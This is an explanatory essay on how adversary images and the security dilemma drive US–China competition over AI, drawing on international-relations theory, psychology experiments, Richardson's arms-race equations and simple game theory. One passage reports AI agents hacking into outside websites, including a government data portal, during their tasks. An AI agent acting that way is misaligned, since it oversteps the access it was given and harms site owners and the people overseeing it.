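# Adversary images and the AI arms race between great powers

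## What adversary images are and why they matter to AI

An adversary image is a settled belief that another state is hostile, which shapes how people interpret whatever that state does next. Scholars of international politics developed the idea largely during the Cold War to explain why governments that did not want to fight each other kept arming. It matters to artificial intelligence because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have to decide how fast to build the technology and what to sell and promise each other, without knowing for sure what the other wants.

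A recent American rule shows how much two interpretations of the same act can differ. American export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or access abroad, already restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

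BIS (2026) presented the rule as protection against foreigners using sensitive American technology to harm American security. But China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi Jinping had provided the frame for such measures in March 2023, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of containing and suppressing China.

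The text of the rule supports both readings. An American official can point to its exemption for the recommendation software of online shops and social media, which suggests a narrow purpose, while a Chinese official can point out that it covers companies based on where they are headquartered, regardless of how they use the chips. The Straits Times reported a third reading, in which officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions inside the Trump administration and so saw reason to court the president.

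Washington has also interpreted its rival's intentions. In July 2017 China published a national plan to catch up in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become a global leader by 2030. A government might well write such a plan to make its country richer. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Trump's first term, describes the reaction in Washington, which the head of one technology trade group called "hysteria". Official Chinese talk of fusing civilian and military technology had contributed to it.

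### Images, tribalism and judgement

Suppose three Americans distrust a Chinese promise about AI. The first remembers that Xi agreed in 2015 to rule out government hacking of companies for commercial gain, and that later reports, which Brookings mentions, suggested China had resumed it. She is judging China's conduct, and better evidence could change her mind. The second distrusts the promise because Chinese officials made it, and would accept the same words from London. This is tribalism, which means favouring one's own group and distrusting another because of group membership, regardless of what the other has done. The third holds an adversary image, so he would see a trick if China signed an agreement and an admission of guilt if it refused.

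People can slide from any of these positions into another, and most officials probably hold a mixture. MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes the theory of tribalism for students as the view that humans are "groupish" and readily sort themselves into competing groups. The psychologists Muzafer and Carolyn Sherif supported this view with field experiments.

An adversary image can also be correct, because some states are hostile. A person with a fixed picture of a state as hostile will be right for as long as it stays hostile, but he would keep the same picture if the state changed. Someone who is justified in judging a rival dangerous has some idea of what the rival could do to disprove that judgement.

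Van Evera's *What Were They Thinking?* lists both exaggerating and underestimating another state's hostility as causes of war. A state that takes a hard line still needs to understand its rival, because threats work by influencing what the rival believes. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* warns that deterrence policies will probably misfire if leaders do not understand how their counterparts see the world.

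### The security dilemma and two models of conflict

Two states can become enemies even if neither intends to. The political scientist John Herz named this trap the security dilemma in 1950. The historian Herbert Butterfield, who described it at about the same time, emphasized that each side feels its own fear vividly and cannot quite believe that the other side is afraid too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the definition that scholars now usually quote, which is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind.

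States can rarely protect themselves in ways that alarm only aggressors, as window bars alarm only burglars. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany's navy was a weapon against Britain, but the British overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to German colonies and trade.

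Like a navy, and unlike window bars, AI can be used to attack as well as to defend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could improve a country's cybersecurity and is also a potent tool for breaching another country's. AI can also do harm that nobody ordered. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar incident was not a deliberate attack.

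How the other government interpreted that assurance would depend a good deal on its image of the sender. Jervis argues that a state reacts faster and harder to the same event when it expects the other state to be an adversary, and that it may even welcome the growing strength of a potential ally. After Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. A rival's capability therefore explains only part of the alarm it causes, and an excellent British AI laboratory would presumably alarm few people in Washington.

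Jervis traces the worst cases to two linked failures of empathy. A state fails to see that its weapons frighten others. It also assumes that others know it is peaceful, so when they object, it wrongly concludes that they must be planning aggression. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether only a country planning aggression need fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and referred anyone who complained to the Bible passage about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Any official defending a chip control today could reason the same way.

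Jervis's earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), set out two explanations of how such conflicts grow. The MIT OpenCourseWare course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarizes both.

In the spiral model, conflict grows from mutual fear between states that would accept peace. One state punishes another and expects better behaviour. The other, frightened or angry, behaves worse. The first concludes that it punished too mildly and punishes harder, when reassurance would have helped. This continues until two countries with minor differences become enemies.

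In the deterrence model, conflict comes from an aggressive state that exploits weakness, so firmness at the start helps prevent it. If another state makes a concession and expects goodwill, the aggressor decides that its threats have worked and makes new demands. By the time the conceding state stands firm, the aggressor no longer believes its warnings, goes too far, and sets off a war.

The two models therefore lead to opposite policies, and the right policy for one kind of rival makes the other kind behave worse. Jervis gives an example of each error. France may have suffered for being too suspicious of Germany in the 1920s. The British, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Applied to AI, the spiral model supports talks, fewer surprises and restraint in controls, while the deterrence model supports strict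 controls and a lead that the rival cannot hope to close. Nearly every dispute over AI policy between the United States and China depends on which model fits.

MIT OpenCourseWare offers some tests for choosing between them. One is whether the other state has large aims beyond those it declares, and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. Firmness is safest with an aggressor that knows it is one. Another is whether the other state believes its claims are legitimate, which makes standing firm more dangerous. A third is whether gaining some of the disputed resources would help a state take more.

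For AI, these tests support different policies. China's leaders by all appearances think their country is entitled to advanced technology, which favors reassurance. But computing power may well be cumulative, since a country can use it to build systems that help build better systems, and that favors firmness. The test of China's aims matters most, and its result is the most disputed.

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes spirals that start from misperception from those that start from the security dilemma, where a state deliberately takes protective measures that it knows threaten others. Better information can correct a misperception. When both sides see the situation clearly and still feel unsafe, they need something stronger, such as verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement, or a costly signal, an action that reveals a state's intentions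 because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it.

### Three contests called "the AI race"

People use "the AI race" for at least three contests, and evidence about one often turns up as proof about another.

Companies compete for customers, investment, researchers and the best model, within each country as much as between countries. Some openly aim to build AI that exceeds human ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Meta and the Chinese firm Alibaba among the established companies now doing so.

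Governments compete over frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and the chips and electricity it requires. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

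Armed forces are also putting AI into weapons and command systems, often using software far less advanced than frontier models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent distinguished this contest from the one between governments when he described what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He said both leaders accepted that a human must be involved in any major military operation, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" for AI supremacy (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

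An impressive model from a Chinese company is good evidence about the first of these contests, between companies, but weak evidence about whether Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence before Washington. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, based on China's public statements and actions. They also doubt that the American effort is consistent, since Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. An arms race in the strict sense is a competitive build-up in which each side expands its capability largely in response to the other. Two countries that both invest heavily in a profitable technology may appear to be in an arms race without meeting that definition.

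### Why a decisive advantage makes intentions matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across most tasks, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice, a comparison used by Rendall and colleagues. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, and the White House says that Xi agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI". When "super intelligence" appears in the name of a government dialogue, it usually means AI in general.

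A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Amadori and colleagues describe why some people expect AI to produce one. In their scenario, AI systems eventually do most AI research. Progress then compounds, so a leader with a small head start pulls further ahead every month. The leader uses its systems for military research and develops weapons, cyberattacks or missile defences that can cheaply neutralise a rival's forces, perhaps even its nuclear forces. It can then stop every other AI programme, making its lead permanent.

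Each step is open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies to carry the leader's secrets abroad before the lead brings much advantage. Members of a large school, which Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance between states.

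The belief has effects whether or not it is true, because a state must consider what it would lose by misjudging its rival. Jervis argues that a state can wait for clear evidence if it could survive being cheated, but must otherwise act on the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb, then called "the super". Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

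Anyone who believes AI will give its winner a decisive advantage reasons like those supporters. If coming second means losing everything for good, a mistake about the winner can't be corrected later, and what matters most is what the rival would do with unlimited power, which nobody can observe. Jervis adds that even leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors. A government therefore has to guess how another will behave years from now, possibly under new leaders, and an adversary image provides a ready-made guess.

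The fear could lead to a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but they do not rule it out, especially if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. If the sceptics are right about the technology, a Chinese or American lead would be a setback for the other side, and intentions would matter about as much as in any other great-power rivalry.

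### The countries involved, and a short timeline

The United States and China are the main case because no other country comes close to either in AI. Early in their rivalry, Brookings counted roughly 4,500 AI companies worldwide, with about half operating in the United States and a third in China.

Russia is on the same American list of restricted destinations as China, but it matters here mostly as a nuclear power. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for talks in Shenzhen. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) had named denuclearisation as a likely subject.

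America's partners supply and house the technology. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for producing them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips, but the November rule requires them to know who owns their customers.

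Controls and talks have alternated since 2017, and in 2026 they happened almost at the same time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* gives the dates of that year's summits.

- **July 2017:** China publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan.
- **October 2022:** The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
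- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI risks, in Geneva.
- **November 2024:** Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **November 2024:** The congressional commission calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into tiers for chip exports; Washington never enforces it.
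- **July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes an AI plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
- **December 2025:** Trump says he will let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- **September 2026:** They meet in Washington and agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.
- **16 November 2026:** BIS releases its rule on renting advanced chips abroad and rescinds the Diffusion Rule.
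- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third summit of the year.

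## How adversary images form and resist correction

An adversary image usually forms in stages. People sort themselves and others into groups, attribute the other group's behaviour to its character, interpret new evidence to fit that explanation, and undervalue whatever the other group offers. Psychologists and political scientists have mostly studied these stages one at a time, so the sequence is pieced together from separate experiments. Most of the evidence comes from students and ordinary citizens, and only some from people who run governments.

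### Sorting people into groups

In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested how little it takes for people to favour their own side when the usual reasons, such as an old quarrel or something to gain, are removed. They asked boys aged 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky (FORRT, *Minimal Group Effect*). Each boy then learned privately which group he belonged to, supposedly because of his answers. The painting version involved 48 boys from one state school in Bristol, and the experimenters actually assigned them at random (Neeson, *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*). Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. His choices never affected his own payment.

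The boys gave more to their own group. Many also passed up choices that would have earned more for the two groups combined, or for their own group, to leave the other group further behind.

A government makes a similar choice when it accepts slower progress at home to keep a rival further behind, but unlike the boys, it may have good reason to fear the other side's strength. The experiment shows that favouritism can start without any conflict. It doesn't show that hatred follows, and the boys in Bristol had only pocket money at stake.

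The Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysed surveys of elites and the public in the United States and China, and found that people who considered their own nation exceptional did not necessarily denigrate the other. Something else must therefore lead people to see another country as hostile rather than just different. *Racism and security dilemmas* (Johnston, 2023) proposes that ideas of racial difference may be partly responsible between Americans and Chinese people. It draws on psychology, neuroscience and evidence about racial thinking in both countries, but its account of how states come into conflict is a plausible hypothesis that has not been tested.

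### Attributing motives

Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American social psychologist who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union and talked with people there. In 1961 he reported that their distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them" (quoted in Abbe, 2026, *Perceiving a Competitor*). He called this similarity a mirror image. People on each side told him that the other government was the aggressor, that it deceived its own citizens and that nobody could trust it. He warned that such beliefs could become self-fulfilling.

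Bronfenbrenner also described some American schoolchildren who saw photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. The children said that American roads had trees for shade, but suggested that the Russians had planted theirs to hide what lay behind them or to keep prisoners busy.

This evidence is informal. Bronfenbrenner did not draw a sample, and Soviet citizens had good reason to be careful with a foreign visitor. Two pictures can also mirror each other without being equally wrong. If two neighbours accuse each other of theft, one accusation may be true and the other false.

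Stuart Oskamp tested the double standard more directly in the mid-1960s. He gave American college students lists of friendly and hostile actions that both superpowers had taken, and asked them to rate each one. They rated an action more favourably when the United States had taken it. This result is harder to dismiss than Bronfenbrenner's conversations because the wording of the action stayed the same. It doesn't prove that the students were irrational, since the same missile can be more worrying when a government with worse aims has it. But they were judging the act by their opinion of the country, and would then presumably count the act as further evidence about the country.

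One source of this habit is what psychologists call the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain people's actions by their lasting character rather than their circumstances. Abbe reports that Americans fall back on such explanations when motives are unclear, while East Asians tend to consider a wider range of causes. A general habit of considering context evidently does not prevent a hostile image of a particular rival. Abbe finds that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be becoming as negative.

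Jervis identified another error from diplomatic history. Leaders tend to see a rival government as more unified and deliberate than it is. They know how muddled their own government is because they sit in its meetings, but they see only what the rival says and does. So they treat a minister's speech, a customs ruling and a naval patrol as parts of one plan.

The American rule on renting chips abroad came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and a Chinese official could easily have mistaken the timing for a deliberate insult. Some officials in Beijing instead blamed divisions inside the Trump administration, though they may have said so only because it was useful.

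The political scientist Richard Herrmann and his colleagues studied what kinds of pictures result. Their image theory starts from judgements about a country's strength, its cultural standing, and whether its goals threaten one's own country or offer it an opportunity. Certain combinations produce certain images:

- **Enemy:** a country of similar strength and standing whose goals threaten one's own.
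- **Ally:** a country of similar strength and standing whose goals are compatible.
- **Degenerate:** a strong country that has lost its will or its morals, so that others feel tempted to push it.
- **Colony:** a weaker country of lower standing that others feel entitled to direct.

In the enemy image, the adversary's leaders are also ruthless, united and cunning, and they back down when someone stands up to them. Anyone who holds this image has in effect adopted the deterrence model without comparing it with the spiral model.

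In 1997 Herrmann, James Voss and two colleagues published experiments on whether people who see some of these elements in a country assume the others. They gave American students some features of a country and looked at which other features the students inferred and which policies they preferred. The students mostly inferred the missing features as the theory predicts, and their feelings about the country also affected their judgements. If officials do the same, a few alarming facts about a rival's strength and aims could lead them to assume a master plan without evidence of one. However, the students had little more than a short description to work from, whereas an intelligence analyst has files, colleagues and years of experience with the country.

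### Filtering evidence

Ole Holsti studied how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, handled evidence about the Soviet Union over several years. Holsti scored 3,584 statements in which Dulles judged the Soviet Union, taken from 434 of his public documents, including speeches and congressional testimony. Dulles noticed when Soviet policy became more or less hostile, but his general opinion of the Soviet Union barely changed in response. His estimate of Soviet strength did change, because whenever Soviet behavior improved, he concluded that the country was weak or failing.

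In 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic difficulty and suggested that the men might go to work on deadlier weapons. Holsti called this way of thinking the "inherent bad faith" model. Someone who thinks this way takes a rival's bad behavior as evidence of its nature and explains away its good behavior as a sign of trouble or a trick.

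The model also implies that the sensible response to a concession is more pressure, because if better behaviour is a sign of weakness, then pressure must be working. An American official who thought this way would take China's agreement to an AI dialogue in September 2026 as proof that chip controls hurt China, and would want to tighten them.

Holsti's result calls for some caution. Dulles's public statements were partly meant to persuade Congress and the allies, so he may have thought differently in private. He was also known for his rigid anti-communism, which makes him unrepresentative of secretaries of state. And a low opinion of the Soviet government was hardly absurd in the year its tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising. But Holsti's argument depends only on Dulles's failure to respond to changes in Soviet conduct that he himself had noticed, not on whether he was right about Moscow.

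### Discounting offers

People can think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, an effect that Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger called reactive devaluation. In 1986 they and their colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. Of those told that the plan came from Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent thought it was even-handed or good for the United States. The figure was 80 per cent among those told that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and 44 per cent among those told that it came from Mikhail Gorbachev.

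Ross's group found something similar at Stanford University, where students wanted the university to sell its investments in companies that did business in South Africa. When students compared two compromise plans, they thought less of whichever one they believed the university was about to adopt. They were dealing with the same university either way, but a concession seemed smaller once it was available.

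In 2002, Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward and colleagues published a test from a much more bitter conflict. They showed Israeli Jews a peace plan written by Israeli negotiators. Participants who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it lower than those who believed it came from their own government.

The pedestrians' reaction is defensible. Gorbachev's advisers knew far more about missiles than they did, and a plan those advisers liked might well contain a catch. Knowing who proposed a plan is useful, especially when the terms are hard to judge. But a negotiator who discounts every offer for this reason will never find one good enough, because the rival's willingness to make an offer will always count against it. The remedy is presumably to have someone check the terms, which a foreign ministry, unlike a pedestrian, is able to do.

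A state can also try to show goodwill through its actions. Yoder and Haynes tested such reassurance in a laboratory, using a game based on a formal model of the security dilemma. The players cooperated less than the model predicts, and their cooperation depended heavily on how much they already trusted each other. Reassurance therefore seems to work worst where distrust is greatest, which is where it is most needed. But it can work. IGCC (2021) described an experiment in which photographs of Trump with Kim Jong-un, the North Korean leader, made Americans less bellicose towards North Korea. The experiment measured public attitudes, and it doesn't show how long the effect would last after another missile test.

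### Why taking the other side's view does not always calm people

Scholars and diplomats often recommend perspective-taking, or deliberately considering how the other side sees a situation. If security dilemmas persist partly because people cannot see how their own weapons frighten others, considering how those weapons look to the other side should make people less suspicious of that side.

For *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in which members of the public in China and the United States considered each other's country. One aim was to find out whether ordinary people show the failure of empathy that Jervis described in statesmen.

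They found evidence of this thinking in both publics. A summary of the study on Kertzer's website says it was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents, but one on Quek's University of Hong Kong faculty page says only that it appeared in both countries, so the finding that both publics think this way is safer to rely on. The security dilemma is a theory about states, and before this evidence that Americans and Chinese people think this way about each other, critics could say that nobody had shown the psychology it assumes.

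The researchers also tested perspective-taking as a remedy. It changed which policies people preferred, but often moved them towards escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary, the exercise can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, reports that after the same action by the other country, the exercise led some people to escalate and others to de-escalate, depending on what they already believed about the adversary.

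Suppose two Americans try to see the chip rental rule as an official in Beijing would. One already thinks China's leaders are nervous about their country's future. She imagines a government that has lost access to something its economy needs, so she favours an explanation and perhaps a wider exemption. The other thinks they are patient aggressors. He imagines a government that is furious that the rule obstructs its plan for dominance and is looking for a way round it, so he wants the rule tightened. Both have made an honest effort, but their conclusions mainly reflect what they already believed.

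Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found this pattern in three other experiments. Perspective-taking made hawks, who favour using force, more hawkish and doves more dovish. They attribute this to people starting from their own beliefs and not adjusting far enough. According to Landau-Wells, *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, by Casler and Groves, found that perspective-taking increased support for international cooperation only among Americans with certain partisan leanings.

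Another possible reason is that people are bad at the task. Landau-Wells tested this with 839 Americans and two issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half rated how much their issue threatened them in nine ways, such as physical harm or financial loss, and how it made them feel. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Because she had the real answers, she could measure how accurate the guesses were, which scholars of international politics can almost never do. She also compared the guesses with random answers.

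On average the guessers did better than chance, but only because of those who agreed that the issue was dangerous. Those who did not see much danger guessed within the range of real answers less often than random guessing would have. Their misses were closer than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but had the wrong picture of the others. Sharing a belief about the danger mattered more than sharing a party or an ideology. Asking people to think about the others' emotions first didn't help, even though some scholars of international politics recommend it.

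The participants were Americans guessing about other Americans, with no enemy involved and nobody trying to deceive them. Guessing what frightens a secretive government on another continent should be harder. But a diplomat can study one government for decades, while the participants had a few minutes.

Accurate perspective-taking can also alarm people. An American who correctly understands how much Chinese leaders want control of Taiwan may become more worried about a war. If he then favours a stronger defence, the exercise has not necessarily failed. The experiments measure whether people become more cooperative, but more cooperation is an improvement only if the rival would respond in kind.

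The best contrary evidence comes from diplomacy. For *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*, Baker (2019) interviewed former American officials about relations with Iran. He argues that key officials developed specific capacities for empathy, and that these played an important and neglected part in reducing tension. However, the officials were describing their own success, and a researcher might choose this case because tension fell. Still, the difference from the survey experiments may be real, because working diplomats can ask the other side questions and find out that they were mistaken, while survey respondents can only imagine the other side.

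Abbe thinks that perspective-taking is necessary but that competition makes it more biased just when accuracy matters most. She therefore recommends what she calls perspective seeking, in which officials collect information that could show their assumptions to be wrong. She thinks the United States is badly placed to do this because few Americans speak a Chinese language and travel between the United States and China has fallen since the pandemic began in 2020.

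### Do leaders and governments do better?

These findings about students may also apply to presidents, even though presidents have more experience, access to secret information, and more at stake. In 2022, Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tried on both political elites and the public, and analyzed 12 rounds of foreign policy surveys covering 43 years. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently elites and citizens make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes came from the elites' demographic characteristics rather than their expertise.

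Kertzer, Keren Yarhi-Milo and Renshon tested costly signals in an experiment with current and former decision-makers from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. The signals affected how determined the leaders judged another state to be, but leaders differed in how credible they found the same signal. This difference depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience.

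In *The Damocles Delusion*, Caleb Pomeroy argues that people who feel their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, and so see more threats. He supports this with experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and a large body of Cold War documents by American officials. The result is surprising because one would expect weak countries to be more fearful. If he is right, a country that pulls ahead may not feel any safer.

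None of these studies observed a head of government deciding what to do about a rival's AI. The Knesset experiment used a survey, and the documents show only what officials wrote, not everything they thought. Still, the studies make it hard to assume that leaders are exempt.

Governments also decide in groups, but groups were as biased as individuals in three large experiments by Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues. The experiments covered several biases, including reactive devaluation and the tendency to see other people's actions as intentional. Having a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. In a later experiment, published in 2025, Kertzer and his colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less when new information arrived.

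Real advisers also influence leaders' decisions. Kertzer, Tyler Jost and colleagues studied 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 officials was. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a confrontational policy, even after accounting for the president's own views. However, presidents may invite more hawks when a situation is already dangerous.

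Abbe recommends that governments go beyond ordinary group discussion by using red teams, whose job is to argue as the opponent would, and premortems, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and work out why. She also wants leaders to slow decisions down, because fatigue and time pressure make people rely on intuition. Research by Brian Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer supports this advice, finding that intuition favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. Their evidence comes from an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War texts and a case study of Reagan.

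However, the same three researchers think that the instinct to retaliate evolved because it worked. Our ancestors did face people who would exploit any weakness, and some governments now face states that would do the same. A quick, suspicious judgement about a hostile rival can be correct, while Chamberlain's slow, thoughtful judgement about Hitler was wrong. Psychological research can provide good evidence that a belief would have survived contrary evidence, but finding out whether the belief is true requires studying the rival itself.

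An institution can also amplify a hostile image without changing many minds. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) draws on more than 50 interviews and a survey of nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals. Their views on China were more varied than talk of a rigid Washington consensus suggests. Yet many described groupthink, or what some called "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure. If doves keep quiet to protect their careers, Chinese analysts who read what Washington publishes will see a more united and hostile country than the professionals described in private.

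## How suspicion turns into an arms race

When a country looks more hostile than it is, its rival may arm in response. Simple mathematical models show how that response can grow into an arms race, and where an adversary image adds to it. The numbers in the examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured how strongly the US government reacts to a new Chinese data centre. The models still show which beliefs matter and what happens if they are wrong.

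### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars, the British mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race between two countries with a pair of equations. According to PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, each country in the model arms in response to the other's weapons and holds back because of the burden of its own. Call the first country's arms x and the second country's arms y. Then:

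dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' arms grow. The letters a and b stand for how strongly each country reacts to its rival, and m and n for how strongly cost restrains it. The letters g and h stand for grievance, the hostility that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

The build-up stops when both speeds are zero, so that mx = ay + g and ny = bx + h. Dividing the equation for y by n gives y = (bx + h)/n. Putting this into the equation for x and multiplying by n gives mnx = abx + ah + ng, and therefore:

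x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab)

The countries settle at a stable level of arms only if mn exceeds ab, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. If ab is larger, each side responds to an increase with one big enough to provoke a still bigger response. Arms then grow until something outside the equations, such as bankruptcy or war, stops them.

Suppose that a and b are 0.5 and the other four numbers are 1. Each country wants one unit of arms because of its grievance, plus half a unit for every unit the rival has. If both start with no arms, they aim first for 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and end up at 2.

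An adversary image can enter this model as grievance. If both grievances double, the arms level doubles to 4. The image can also enter as reaction, when officials treat whatever the rival builds as a sign of its plans. If a and b rise from 0.5 to 0.9 while grievance stays at 1, the level rises to 10, and nine of those ten units are a response to the other side's arms. Two countries with a modest quarrel can therefore arm far more heavily than two with a serious one if they react more strongly to each other's weapons.

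Both countries can end up with more arms even if only one becomes more suspicious. If the first country's reaction rises to 0.9 and the second's stays at 0.5, the first country's arms settle at about 3.5 and the second's at about 2.7. The second country has over a third more arms than before, although its attitude has not changed. An analyst in the first country may well take that increase as proof that the suspicion was right.

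Goodwill can also fail to prevent an arms race when reactions are strong. Suppose both grievances are −1, so each country would rather disarm, but a and b are 1.1. The countries disarm if both start with fewer than 10 units, but they race if both start with more than 10, because each is reacting to what the other already has.

Richardson tested his model on military spending before the First World War. The economist Ron Smith, quoted by PRIO, finds it a plausible description of hostile neighbours and notes some evidence that similar models fit the military spending of India and Pakistan. But those two countries have fought several wars, and their budgets are fairly easy to compare. For AI, it isn't obvious what x should measure, since chips, electricity, researchers and military software could all count.

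The cost terms also behave differently for AI, because a data centre may make money, while a warship is a burden on the country that builds it. If profit lowers m and n from 1 to 0.6, with reactions at 0.5 and grievances at 1, the level rises to 10, as it did when suspicion grew. A build-up for profit could look the same from abroad as one driven by fear.

People disagree about whether an AI arms race exists. The defence analyst Paul Scharre reserves the term for abnormal growth in military spending, and finds that military spending on AI falls well short of that. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) accepts that finding but defends "arms race" as an imperfect metaphor for competition driven by mutual fear.

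### When trust helps and when it does not

Richardson's countries react mechanically. Real governments also try to guess what the rival will do next, and game theory deals with such guesses. In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint to winning a race, but races if it expects the other to race. One government's payoffs might be these:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
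| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so restraint is better only if p is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent holds back, because restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. At 60 per cent it races, because racing is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4, although it would still much prefer that neither side raced.

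An adversary image lowers p. It also makes defeat look worse, because a government that holds one expects a hostile winner to use its lead harshly. If the payoff for showing restraint while the rival races falls from 0 to −4, the government needs to be 86 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint, rather than 67 per cent, before restraint is the better choice.

A government may be confident that its rival is peaceful and still race, because it thinks the rival distrusts it and will race out of fear. Each side therefore has to worry about whether the other trusts it, as well as whether the other is peaceful.

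If the 3 becomes a 5, a government gains more by racing against a restrained rival than from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing yields 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if it races, so racing is better either way. Trust does not help here, since a government that is certain of its rival's restraint gains by exploiting it. The payoffs have to change. Jervis showed that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain less by exploiting the other side, lose less by being exploited, and gain more from mutual restraint.

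A government can also be wrong about which game its rival is playing. Suppose both countries have a 3 in that box, but each believes the other has a 5. Each concludes that the other will race whatever happens, so it races too and doesn't think an agreement is worth proposing, even though both countries would have kept one.

### Which game superintelligence resembles

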